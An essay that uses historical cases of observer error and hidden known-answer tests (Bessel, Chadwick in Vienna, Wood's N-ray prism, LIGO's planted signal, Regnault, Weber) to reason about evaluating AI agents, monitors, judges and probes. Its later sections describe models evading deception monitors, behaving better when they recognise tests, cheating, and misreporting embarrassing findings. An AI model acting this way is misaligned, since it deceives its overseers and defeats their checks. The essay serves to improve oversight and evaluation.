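Bessel found bigger differences than Maskelyne had. In May 1823 he told his colleague Wilhelm Struve that the astronomer Argelander observed 1.22 seconds later than he did and Walbeck 1.02 seconds later. Struve observed 0.22 seconds earlier than Walbeck, so Bessel worked out that Struve observed 0.80 seconds later than he did and should observe 0.42 seconds earlier than Argelander. Such a chain lets astronomers compare people who have never observed together, as long as nobody's habits change between comparisons. Two months later Bessel wrote that observers' habits did change. He was sure that he and at least two of the other three observed incorrectly, but he could not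 tell who was closest to the truth.

Astronomers could often avoid the problem without measuring the observer's error. Hoffmann quotes Friedrich Nicolai, who pointed out in 1821 that an observer who times every star late by the same amount still gets the intervals between them right. Astronomers only had to make sure that the same observer timed the whole series.

### Airy's observatory

George Airy, Astronomer Royal from 1835 to 1881, needed to combine the results of several observers at Greenwich. Schaffer (1988), in *Astronomers Mark Time*, argues that the managers of the great observatories responded to differences between observers by watching their subordinates closely, dividing the labour and mechanising observation. According to *Overseeing the Production of Space and Time*, Belteki's history of Airy's main telescope, junior staff at Greenwich produced the data, skilled assistants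 checked it as they went along, and Airy checked it again before publication. In the final calculations, his staff subtracted each observer's personal equation and corrected for the telescope's tilt and misalignment. Adolescent boys did much of the observatory's computing, and according to *When Life Interrupts Science*, Airy worked hard to reduce the skill their jobs required.

Airy's chronograph, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Airy chronograph* dates to 1854, replaced the eye-and-ear method. The observer now pressed a button as the star reached each wire, and an electric signal recorded the moment in another building. E. Walter Maunder, an assistant at Greenwich, described tapping at one wire, then again three or four seconds later (reprinted in RH, 2009, *Friday May 18, 1894*). Observers no longer had to estimate tenths of a second by ear, so they could not round them off as Kinnebrook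 had. They still took time to press the button after seeing the star on the wire, and this delay differed from person to person.

To measure that delay against a true time, astronomers built artificial stars. Airy's successor, William Christie, described his machine in *Description of the Personal Equation Machine of the Royal Observatory, Greenwich*. Clockwork carried a plate with small pinholes along rails in front of the telescope. Daylight shining through a pinhole looked like a star, and electrical contacts recorded when it actually crossed each wire. Christie wanted the conditions of ordinary observing "reproduced as closely as possible", so observers used their usual telescope, and he could vary the star's speed, direction and brightness. To keep the test realistic after the telescope got a new system of wires, the machine's frame had to go back to its makers for alteration in 1894.

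### A correction that kept changing

William Rogers, who directed the observatory at Alfred University, had already used artificial stars to test whether an observer's personal equation stays the same. For *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations* (1869), he and two colleagues made about 8,000 observations of paper stars on a rotating cylinder. On 23 November 1867 Rogers was 0.10 seconds later than his colleague Babcock, but six days afterwards he was 0.05 seconds earlier. Using the difference measured on the first date to correct observations made on the second would have made the results worse.

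Extreme tiredness made hardly any difference, but the timings of an observer who went without food for thirty hours shifted by about 0.03 seconds. Rogers's own error shrank after he learned what it was, and when he deliberately assumed that he was observing late, his timings moved earlier. He suggested that observers might do better not to know their personal equation, though he admitted that his expectations could have influenced this result.

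An observer's error could also depend on how large or bright the star appeared. In Rogers's trials, the gap between him and his colleague Tomlinson was about 0.08 seconds wider for a large artificial star than for small ones, but he found no clear effect of this kind with bright and faint real stars. Astronomers were still studying the question in the 1890s, when Hedrick wrote *On the Variation of the Personal Equation with the Magnitude*. If an observer times faint stars 0.05 seconds later than bright ones, applying the same correction to all of them leaves the faint stars in the catalogue 0.75 arcseconds out of place relative to the bright ones.

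Rogers hoped that astronomers could deal with the drift by testing themselves on artificial stars on the same nights as their real work. On average, he and Tomlinson differed by 0.093 seconds on artificial stars and 0.116 on real ones, but the daily figures he printed did not rise and fall together. On 17 June the difference was 0.110 on artificial stars and 0.06 on real ones, while on 22 June it was 0.085 and 0.16. On this evidence, artificial stars gave a fair estimate of the observers' average difference over a month, but a poor one for any particular day.

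Some observatories used a person as the reference instead. According to Museums Victoria, Pietro Baracchi travelled to each Australian observatory in 1883 and compared his personal equation with those of its main observers. This put all their personal equations on one scale, provided that Baracchi's own did not change as he travelled.

### Error rates of AI research agents

A research agent seems a better subject for this method than Kinnebrook. Hunger does not affect it, and a developer can keep one version of a model unchanged for months. The developer can also run a thousand test tasks on every new version, whereas Christie's staff made only a few trials with their machine in 1885 and 1886 because they had other work. If the model gets 100 of the thousand tasks wrong, its true error rate on tasks of that kind is probably between 8% and 12%.

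But the rate can be very different on another kind of task, or on the same task with different instructions. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time in one set-up and 44% in another, even when it had no teammate's cheating to copy. The rate also varied by model, with the older gpt-4.1 cheating only 9% of the time in the second set-up. Relative to the quantity being measured, these differences are far larger than the variation that worried Bessel.

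Models also differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (the effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The last two rates differ even though both are for Google models of the same generation, so a developer who switched from one to the other would need a new measurement. A developer who changed the effort setting would also need one, since a rate measured at maximum effort may not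 hold at a lower setting.

Even a stable rate of this kind doesn't let the user correct individual answers. Kinnebrook's lateness was an amount of time, so taking 0.8 seconds off each reading would have improved most of them, but a guess is either right or wrong and can't be adjusted this way. Suppose Astra answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, it will answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline the rest, and the user still won't know which 24 of its 84 answers are wrong.

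Artificial Analysis can calculate its rates because it has the correct answers, which alignment researchers often don't have. If a developer asks an experienced researcher and an agent to judge the same fifty experiments, the agent might approve 20% more of them. This difference is a relative personal equation, like the ones Bessel measured, and it does not show whether the agent is too lenient or the researcher too strict.

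The tests also have to resemble the work. Answers to short questions are weak evidence of how a model would handle a project that would take a person several days. METR measures time horizons because models fail more often as tasks get longer. A developer could follow Christie by building tests from past projects, with the same tools, instructions and shared files that agents normally have. An agent may still behave differently if it recognises a test, much as Rogers's timing changed once he knew his own error.

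### Correcting a count

A measured error rate is most useful when a principal wants a total and does not need every individual answer to be right. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to look for deception in 10,000 transcripts of a model's conversations, and it flags 900. On transcripts that people have already classified, the monitor caught 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. The developer can estimate the true share of deceptive transcripts as

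(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

which is (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 4.7%. About 470 of the transcripts are deceptive, roughly half the number flagged. The estimate is only as good as the two rates, however.

| Monitor's actual detection rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Deceptive transcripts implied by 900 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | about 470 |
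| 90% | 7% | about 240 |
| 50% | 5% | about 890 |

If the monitor's false alarm rate is two percentage points higher on the new transcripts, perhaps because they cover a different subject, the estimate halves. If real deception is subtler than the examples people classified, and the monitor catches only half of it, the estimate nearly doubles.

Nicolai's rule helps when the developer only wants to know whether something has changed. Suppose training cuts a model's deceptive answers from 20% to 10%. The same monitor, with its original rates, would flag 22% of answers before training and 13.5% afterwards. Both figures are too high, but they correctly show that deception fell. Switching monitors halfway through would spoil the comparison, just as a change of observer spoiled a series of transits.

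Keeping the same monitor is not enough if the training changes what the monitor has to detect. Suppose the model still deceives in 20% of its answers but learns to word them so that the monitor catches only 45% of the deceptive ones. The monitor then flags 13% of all answers, almost the same as after a real improvement. A person could tell the two cases apart by reading 300 of the answers that the monitor passed after training. About 3 or 4 of them would be deceptive if the training had worked, and about 38 if the model had only learned to evade the monitor. This check requires a person who can recognise deception that the monitor missed.

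## Secret tests with known answers

Observers who timed Christie's artificial stars knew the stars were artificial. A principal can often learn more by hiding a test among ordinary work, or by hiding the answer. In a known-answer test, the principal knows the correct result and the delegate does not, so the principal can see when the delegate reports what everyone expects instead of what happened. The physicist James Chadwick used such a test in December 1927, during a dispute between laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna.

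### Counting flashes in the dark

Chadwick worked under Ernest Rutherford at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. They bombarded light elements with alpha particles, the fast helium nuclei that radium and some other radioactive elements give off. An alpha particle that struck a nucleus could knock a proton out of it, and Rutherford and Chadwick wanted to know which elements broke up this way.

They detected the protons by eye. Each particle that hit a screen coated with zinc sulphide made a faint flash, called a scintillation, and an observer counted the flashes through a microscope. Alpha particles made flashes too, but most could not travel as far through matter as the protons, so the physicists put absorbing sheets in front of the screen. The observer saw flashes from both kinds of particle behind thin sheets, but only from protons behind thicker ones.

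Hughes (1993), in *The Radioactivists*, describes similar rules in the two laboratories. Observers let their eyes adapt to the dark, then took turns counting for short periods while a recorder called out the start and end of each period and wrote down the count. They could count for only a limited time each week, because tired eyes gave unreliable results.

By 1924 Rutherford and Chadwick, at Cambridge, had found protons from thirteen elements, but none from carbon or oxygen. Hans Pettersson and Gerhard Kirsch, at the Institute for Radium Research in Vienna, reported that carbon did give protons. The two groups still disagreed three years later, when Kirsch and Pettersson (1927), in *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch a-Partikeln*, acknowledged considerable contradictions between their results and Cambridge's.

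Each side had a physical explanation for the other's mistake. Rutherford and Chadwick suspected that the Viennese were counting unusually long-range alpha particles as protons. The Viennese replied that they could tell the two apart by the brightness of the flash, a method Rutherford privately called "terribly dangerous". The Viennese blamed Cambridge's microscopes and its radioactive source, whose gamma rays made the screen glow, which could hide faint flashes. Chadwick ordered a better microscope and counted about the same number as before.

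Chadwick also tested his counters. Two people watched the same screen through separate microscopes, and each tapped a key on seeing a flash. From the taps that coincided, Chadwick worked out what share of the flashes each person saw, using the same arithmetic that physicists later used for bubble-chamber film. He declared in print that his counters were trustworthy, but Hughes found from Chadwick's notebook that he had run a test in January 1926 at only 10 to 15 flashes a minute, because he could not match the taps at higher rates. In real experiments the counters had to count more than twice as many. The method also assumes that every tap marks a real flash, so it cannot measure how often people see flashes that are not there.

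### Chadwick's trials

Chadwick arrived in Vienna on 7 December 1927. Pettersson at first refused to let him prepare an experiment. That Saturday they made a short run with carbon. Chadwick saw no protons, but two Viennese counters found a few. He wrote to Rutherford that their methods of counting were "quite different from ours".

Chadwick explained the difference four decades later in *Interview of James Chadwick* (Weiner, 1969). The counters, all women, had known throughout what was happening in the experiment. On Monday 12 December, while Pettersson was away, Chadwick left the apparatus as it was and asked the women to count, but he chose the order of the trials himself. He thought they probably knew which element they were bombarding, but he did not tell them how much absorbing material was in front of the screen. He told Rutherford that he ran them up and down the scale "like a cat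 on a piano". Hughes prints the counts that Chadwick sent to Cambridge.

| What could reach the screen | Absorption | Flashes in each 20 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha particles and any protons | 1.2 mm | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
| Protons only | 8.3 mm | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Protons only | 14.7 mm | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| Protons only | 36.3 mm | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| Protons only | 76.6 mm | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
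| Neither (alpha particles cut off) | | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

With the alpha particles cut off, nothing could knock protons out of the carbon, yet the counters still reported 2.25 flashes in 20 seconds. That was more than they reported in any of the trials for protons, so the flashes they reported in those trials need not have come from the carbon.

The numbers are small, however. If stray flashes arrived at random and at a steady rate, the trials rule out only a rate from carbon above about half a flash per 20 seconds. The three zeros in the table suggest that the rate of stray flashes was not quite steady, so even this limit is rough. Chadwick wrote that the results did not prove carbon gave nothing, but made it doubtful that it gave much.

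The Viennese objected that it had been late in the day and the counters' eyes were probably tired. Chadwick changed the conditions slightly, ran more trials the next day, and got the same result. Pettersson was furious. On Wednesday Stefan Meyer, the director of the institute, offered to retract the results publicly. Chadwick asked him to let the matter drop quietly instead, so for almost two years physicists elsewhere went on investigating the disagreement without knowing about the trials.

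### The Viennese side

In his letter, Chadwick called the counters "girls" and said that none of the men counted. In the 1969 interview, he recalled Pettersson saying that women counted more reliably because they would not think while they observed. Later writers assumed the women were technicians.

Maria Rentetzi has shown that this is wrong. *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Interwar Vienna* (Rentetzi, 2004) reports that women made up more than a third of the institute's personnel between 1919 and 1934. They were experienced researchers or research students and published at the same rate as the men. Her earlier thesis, *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Vienna, 1910-1938* (Rentetzi, 2003), indicates that the three women who did the counting were apparently Elisabeth Kara-Michailova, Marietta Blau and Elisabeth Rona. Kara-Michailova designed scintillation counters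 and had spent years studying how the flashes from protons and alpha particles differed in brightness. Blau was developing a way to record protons on photographic plates. Rona had trained at Marie Curie's institute in Paris to prepare polonium, the source the Viennese favoured. Rentetzi doubts that Pettersson meant his remark about women seriously, because his reports describe a team in which each member had a research theme and the others helped with it.

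Rentetzi's evidence makes Chadwick's precaution look more necessary. A technician who knew nothing about the theory would have had no particular number in mind, but Kara-Michailova knew what each thickness of absorber ought to do, and the dispute was partly about her own method of telling the flashes apart. Her expertise made her a better observer but also gave her firmer expectations. Chadwick said in the interview that the women were perfectly honest and had deluded themselves.

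Hughes points out that the two laboratories were not tested in the same way. When Pettersson visited Cambridge in May 1927, his hosts showed him the apparatus and discussed it with him, but he did not take charge of their counters. Cambridge had also made mistakes with scintillations. Rutherford announced a new particle in 1920, and four years later his laboratory concluded that it did not exist.

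The trials also had weaknesses. The counts Chadwick sent include no run with aluminium, which both laboratories agreed gave protons, so nobody could be sure that tired counters would have noticed real protons that evening. Chadwick was in the room, knew the absorber in each trial and expected to find nothing, so he could have given hints without meaning to. Alternating trials in which the women knew the conditions with trials in which they did not would have measured how much that knowledge affected their counts.

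Evidence from other instruments was mixed. Walther Bothe and H. Fränz in Berlin used an electrical counter in 1927 and found no protons from carbon. But they also found none from fluorine, sodium or silicon, although Cambridge and Vienna had both detected protons from these elements, so their instrument may have missed them. In Vienna, Georg Stetter got results with a mass spectrograph that seemed to support Pettersson. But according to Rentetzi, he had replaced its photographic plates with a scintillation screen and a microscope. His instrument sorted the particles in a new way, but people still had to count flashes in the dark, so it could have the same weakness that Chadwick exposed.

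### The missing prism

Hughes suggests that Meyer accepted Chadwick's findings so readily partly because he knew how easily people deceive themselves in dark rooms. In 1924 Meyer and his colleague Karl Przibram had investigated the young medium Rudi Schneider. They reproduced his séance in Meyer's home, then turned on the lights and showed their guests how they had done it. Meyer would also have remembered N-rays.

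René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, announced N-rays in 1903 as a new kind of radiation that slightly brightened a faint spark or a glowing screen. He said that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and he located its bright lines by eye in a dark room. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood watched a demonstration and secretly removed the prism. He wrote in *Nature* that September that removing it did not seem to affect where the experimenter found the lines. Wood also blocked the rays with his hand and asked an observer to call out whenever he did so, and none of the calls were right.

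Wood did not need statistics for his prism test. With the prism removed there could be no spectrum, so a single set of readings in the usual places showed that the readings did not depend on the rays. Like Chadwick's trials, though, this tested only whether observers reported something that was not there. To find out whether observers overlook something real, a principal has to plant it.

### A false signal from Canis Major

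In 2010, physicists planted a signal of this kind in the data from LIGO and Virgo, American and European detectors of gravitational waves. These waves are tiny ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes, and nobody had yet detected one. A few people sworn to secrecy could add simulated signals to the data. Everyone else knew that this might happen, but not when.

On 16 September 2010 the analysts' software picked out a strong candidate. *Data analysis challenges in transient gravitational-wave astronomy* (2012) reports that noise alone would produce such a candidate about once in 7,000 years. The analysts called it the "Big Dog" because it could have come from the constellation Canis Major. According to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), nearly everyone soon agreed that it was either real or planted. They still analysed it in full, wrote a journal article and voted to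 submit it if the sealed envelope listing the planted signals was empty. When the envelope was opened, it showed that the Big Dog had been planted.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) counts the exercise as a success because the analysts had identified the signal as a probable gravitational wave before they knew its origin. They had more trouble working out what had supposedly produced it. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) reports that their estimates varied significantly with the model they used, and that the version they had at the time gave biased masses for the colliding objects.

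The test contained mistakes. A software bug set part of the signal to zero, and the organisers gave the signal the wrong sign at both LIGO sites, so it did not match the signal in Virgo. Virgo was about four times less sensitive than LIGO, which made the mismatch hard to notice. If Virgo had been more sensitive, analysts might have realised that no real event could look like this.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier, less successful exercise, in which the organisers happened to add a signal while the ground was shaking at one of the detectors. A quality rule removed that stretch of data, so the signal never appeared in the final list of candidates. The analysts had meant to search the removed data too, but the organisers revealed the answer first, so nobody found out whether the analysts would have recognised the signal without help.

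The LIGO analysts had a good reason to treat the Big Dog signal as real even though it might have been a test, because by dismissing it they risked missing the first detection of a gravitational wave.

### What 300 clean tests show

One successful test says little about how often a worker fails. Suppose a worker fails on a share p of tasks, and each test is an independent sample of those tasks. The chance of n tests without a failure is

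(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate p that fits a clean record on n tests, a statistician sets the probability of passing them all, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solves for p. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the upper limit is about 1%. A worker who failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about once in 20 attempts, so the principal can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

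The limit falls slowly as tests are added. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 tests with no failures, and supporting a limit of one in a million takes three million. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 tests supports only a limit of 1.6%. If a developer's agents carry out a million tasks, a limit of 1% still allows nearly 10,000 failures.

The rule assumes that the worker treats tests like any other task. If an AI agent recognises some of the 300 tests and behaves perfectly on those, the developer can learn about its ordinary work only from the tests it fails to recognise.

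| Tests the agent fails to recognise | Highest failure rate on real work that fits 300 clean results |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 0 | no limit |

In every row the developer sees the same 300 clean results. Running more tests of the same kind does not help if the agent recognises all of them.

A rare failure can also escape tests that the agent does not recognise as tests. Suppose an agent reports its findings honestly except when they would embarrass the company that built it. Such findings come up in 1% of its tasks, and it misreports half of them, so it fails on 0.5% of tasks overall. If the developer draws 300 tests at random from real work, there is a 22% chance that none of them reveals a failure. If the developer writes the tests and never thinks of this situation, they will not find the failure. In both cases it is true that the agent's failure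 rate is below 1%, but all the failures fall on the findings that matter most. A developer who did think of this situation could write six tests that all involve embarrassing findings, and the agent would have only a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six.

### AI models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is in a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They took 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. A score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect separation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which suggests that tests of research agents would be harder to disguise.

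A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules in secret, and the rate of such covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

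The same difficulty arises when a new model misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor. It may have improved, or it may only be better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 8%. If the next version recognises 60%, the measured rate falls to 4%, even though both versions misbehave equally often in real tasks.

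Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but they will miss this if the model doesn't write it down. Some researchers therefore intervene inside the model. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a harmless kind of annotation in its code more often when it took a task for a test. They then altered its internal activity to suppress the recognition, and it wrote code as it would have in real use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was in a test. This was a known-answer test of their method, because they had trained the habit into the model themselves and so knew what the right result was.

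A developer who uses this technique on an ordinary model lacks that advantage. If the model misbehaves more after the intervention, the original test may have missed bad behaviour, or the intervention may have damaged the model's judgement. If nothing changes, the intervention may have failed to remove the model's awareness of being tested.

A developer can also make a test out of real work, by taking a task that an agent has already finished and people have checked, and giving it to a fresh copy of the agent with the same files and instructions. Unlike Kara-Michailova, who would have remembered an experiment she had already run, the copy remembers nothing of the first attempt. This is harder to do when the task involves sending messages or using outside services, because the developer must simulate the replies. Mistakes in the simulation can give the test away, as the wrong sign might have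 done at LIGO.

### Hiding the answer from a research agent

The women in Vienna knew that Chadwick was testing them, but the test still worked because they did not know how many flashes to expect. Likewise, a developer who is worried about honest bias in a research agent can hide the answer without hiding the test.

Suppose an agent has to judge whether safety training made a model more truthful. The developer gives it pairs of answers, one from before the training and one from after, in random order and without labels. Even if the agent expects the training to work, it can't favour the trained model without knowing which answers that model wrote. A short program can remove the labels, but the developer also has to check for other clues, such as file names or a change in the model's style.

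The developer can measure the bias with a version of Wood's missing prism. The developer has the same model write both answers in each of 100 pairs, then randomly picks one answer in each pair to label "after training". An unbiased agent should prefer the labelled answer about 50 times. If it does so 70 times, it is responding to the label, since chance would produce a result that high less than once in 10,000 tests. An agent that suspects a trick may ignore the labels, so a score near 50 is weaker evidence of no bias than a score of 70 is of bias.

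Neither exercise shows whether the agent can recognise a real improvement, which was also the weakness of Chadwick's trials without aluminium. To check that, the developer needs pairs in which one answer is known to be false, as when researchers plant flaws in models to test auditing tools. Such pairs are easy to make for questions of fact, but much harder when the question is whether a model is hiding its intentions, because people often do not know the right answer.

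## Trusting instruments when there is no independent standard

Chadwick could catch the Vienna counters' mistake because he knew that carbon could not give off protons once he had cut off the alpha particles. Often nobody has such knowledge. To check a thermometer, a physicist has to compare its reading with the true temperature, but needs a thermometer to learn what that is. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang explains how physicists dealt with this circularity, and NYU lecture notes of the same title reproduce many of the measurements.

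### Regnault's thermometers

Early thermometer makers marked 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, and divided the space between into equal parts. Thermometers filled with different liquids therefore agreed at those two marks but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to work out the true temperature by calculation. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should mix to a temperature halfway between the two. Of the thermometer liquids he tried, mercury came closest to the calculated values. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton disputed this, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

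In 1847, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published results from a test of thermometers that did not require knowing the true temperature. An accurate thermometer must always give the same reading in the same conditions, so all accurate thermometers of one type must agree. Regnault called this comparability. If a type failed, he could reject it without knowing which of its readings were wrong. He tested mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass against an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of trapped air. They all agreed at 100 degrees. The table shows how many degrees each mercury thermometer read above or below the air thermometer at higher temperatures.

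| Air thermometer (°C) | Crystal from Choisy-le-Roi | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | not given | not given |

At 350 degrees, two of the mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled with air at different densities. Up to about 340 degrees they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees, and he decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100.

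Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals, but not that it was correct. Thermometers that were all stuck at 20 degrees would pass his test of comparability. Two types could also both pass and still disagree with each other, and the test could not show which to trust. The result also depends on what counts as a type. At about 320 degrees, a thermometer filled with sulfuric-acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than one filled with air, so if Regnault had treated all gas thermometers as one type, they would have failed too.

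Regnault also had to use mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate. The tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the final reading, and mercury thermometers agreed well at low temperatures.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Regnault's thermometers all clearly responded to heat, but nobody had ever detected a gravitational wave when Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built an instrument to do so in the 1960s. He expected a passing wave to make a large aluminium bar vibrate slightly, and crystals on the bar turned the vibration into an electrical signal. Heat and local disturbances also make a bar vibrate, so Weber used two bars far apart and counted the moments when both signals jumped together. To find out how often this happened by chance, he shifted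 one record in time relative to the other and counted again.

In 1969 Weber reported about seven gravity-wave events a day, roughly a thousand times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory, according to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010). James Levine and Richard Garwin built a detector at IBM to test the claim. If the waves came from our galaxy, they explained in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector* (1975), producing them would use up much of its mass in about 100 million years, but the galaxy is around 10 billion years old. Six other experiments found no waves.

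The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute and argued that they faced a circular problem, which he called the experimenters' regress. A good detector is one that gives the correct result. If waves arrive several times a day, the six other detectors were bad because they missed them, and if they do not, Weber's was bad because it reported them. So physicists could not tell which detectors were good without already knowing whether there were waves, which they needed a good detector to find out.

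In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a presentation on Collins's book, Feiten reports that Weber criticised all six experiments and that some of Weber's critics found fault with five of them. Physicists told Collins they had judged the experimenters partly by personality, reputation, nationality and the prestige of their universities. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten objects that this does not follow, because people may use poor criteria even when good ones are available.

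### Artificial pulses

Weber's critics tried to break the regress by calibrating their detectors with artificial signals. Levine and Garwin put a metal plate near one end of their bar and applied a voltage to it, which shook the bar with a known energy. They did this 100 times at random moments, and their usual computer analysis, which wasn't given the times, found 98 of the pulses. So the detector probably missed no more than about 6% of pulses of that size.

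In 27 days of real data from December 1973, only one pulse stood clearly above the noise. Waves arriving at Weber's 1969 rate would have produced almost 190, if they were as strong as the artificial pulses and affected the bar the same way.

Collins objected to this last assumption, which he called "near identity of effect". The plate pushes and pulls on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on the whole of it. Because of this difference, one physicist calibrated his detector with a small rotating bar, whose changing gravity shook the large one. Weber's critics eventually persuaded him to calibrate with electrical pulses as well. According to Franklin, neither Weber nor the critics who tried his method of analysis could detect the pulses with it. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected this kind of calibration.

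In another defence, Weber admitted that his critics' method of analysis was better at detecting short pulses, and inferred that real gravitational waves must come in longer pulses. He was using his detections as evidence of what the waves were like, although the dispute was about whether he had detected any.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the history of experiments, replied to Collins that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim, even though they followed no formal rule. Weber's critics had exchanged data and programs to check each other's work. They had run his preferred analysis on their own data and found nothing, and had also looked for longer pulses. Weber had also admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences, and had once reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

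The four-hour mistake is especially damaging because people can understand it without knowing what a gravitational wave looks like. If a method finds simultaneous signals in recordings from different times, it can find them when there are none. The mistake does not show that no strong waves were arriving, however. The critics still needed the artificial pulses to argue that.

Franklin accepts that the case is unusual, writing in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that in most experiments the artificial signal is clearly an adequate substitute for the real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light by wavelength. A physicist can check that it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen before using it on an unknown substance. Weber's critics had no known gravitational wave for such a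 check. The physicists at LIGO had none in 2010 either, so they planted a simulated one.

### Two kinds of microscope

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a way to test an instrument without an artificial signal. In his 1983 chapter *Microscopes*, he recalls looking at blood platelets with an electron microscope and seeing small dark dots called dense bodies. The dots might have been part of the platelets, or the microscope might have produced them.

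Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope had produced the dots. He fixed slices of platelets to a metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then stained them and photographed them again with a fluorescence microscope, which records light that the specimen re-emits. The letters let him find the same part of a platelet in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong.

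The two microscopes rely on almost unrelated physical processes. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern again and again. The microscopes' agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement of Regnault's air thermometers, which all relied on the expansion of air and could all have been wrong in the same way.

Hacking adds that the argument is not conclusive. Skaer used the same slices in both microscopes, so damage from the slicing could have appeared in both pictures. But the stain could not have caused the dots, because they were visible in the electron microscope before he applied it.

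The grid is also a known-answer test. A manufacturer draws the grid and its letters at a large size, then shrinks them photographically. Anyone who then sees the right letters through a microscope knows that the instrument shows such shapes correctly. But a metal grid is not much like a living cell, so the test can't rule out errors that arise when a biologist prepares tissue.

### Judges and probes

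Alignment researchers also depend on instruments. An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers for qualities such as honesty. A probe is a small classifier meant to detect behaviour such as lying from the numbers inside a model as it works. In a behavioural audit, a person or an AI agent questions a model and looks for bad behaviour.

A developer can apply Regnault's test to an AI judge by giving it the same transcript several times with slightly different instructions. If its verdicts change, the developer has a good reason to reject the judge. Consistent verdicts, or agreement among several judges, are a weaker reason to trust it, because language models share many of their errors.

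How far a developer can validate a judge depends on what it has to decide. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to decide, among other things, whether a model had brought up submarines when discussing military matters. They could check the judge against reference answers, because a person can easily tell whether a response mentions submarines. They also ran the tests on ordinary models, where the judges reported the odd behaviours being tested for in only 0.02% of responses. A developer can't do the same for a judge that decides whether a model is hiding its intentions, because nobody has a reliable set of reference answers for that question.

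Probes have the same problem. To build one, researchers record a model's internal activity on examples labelled honest or deceptive, train the probe to tell them apart, and test it on further labelled examples. If the labels are wrong, a high score only means that the probe reproduces those errors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have examples they can label with confidence as honest or strategically deceptive. Strategic deception is when a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

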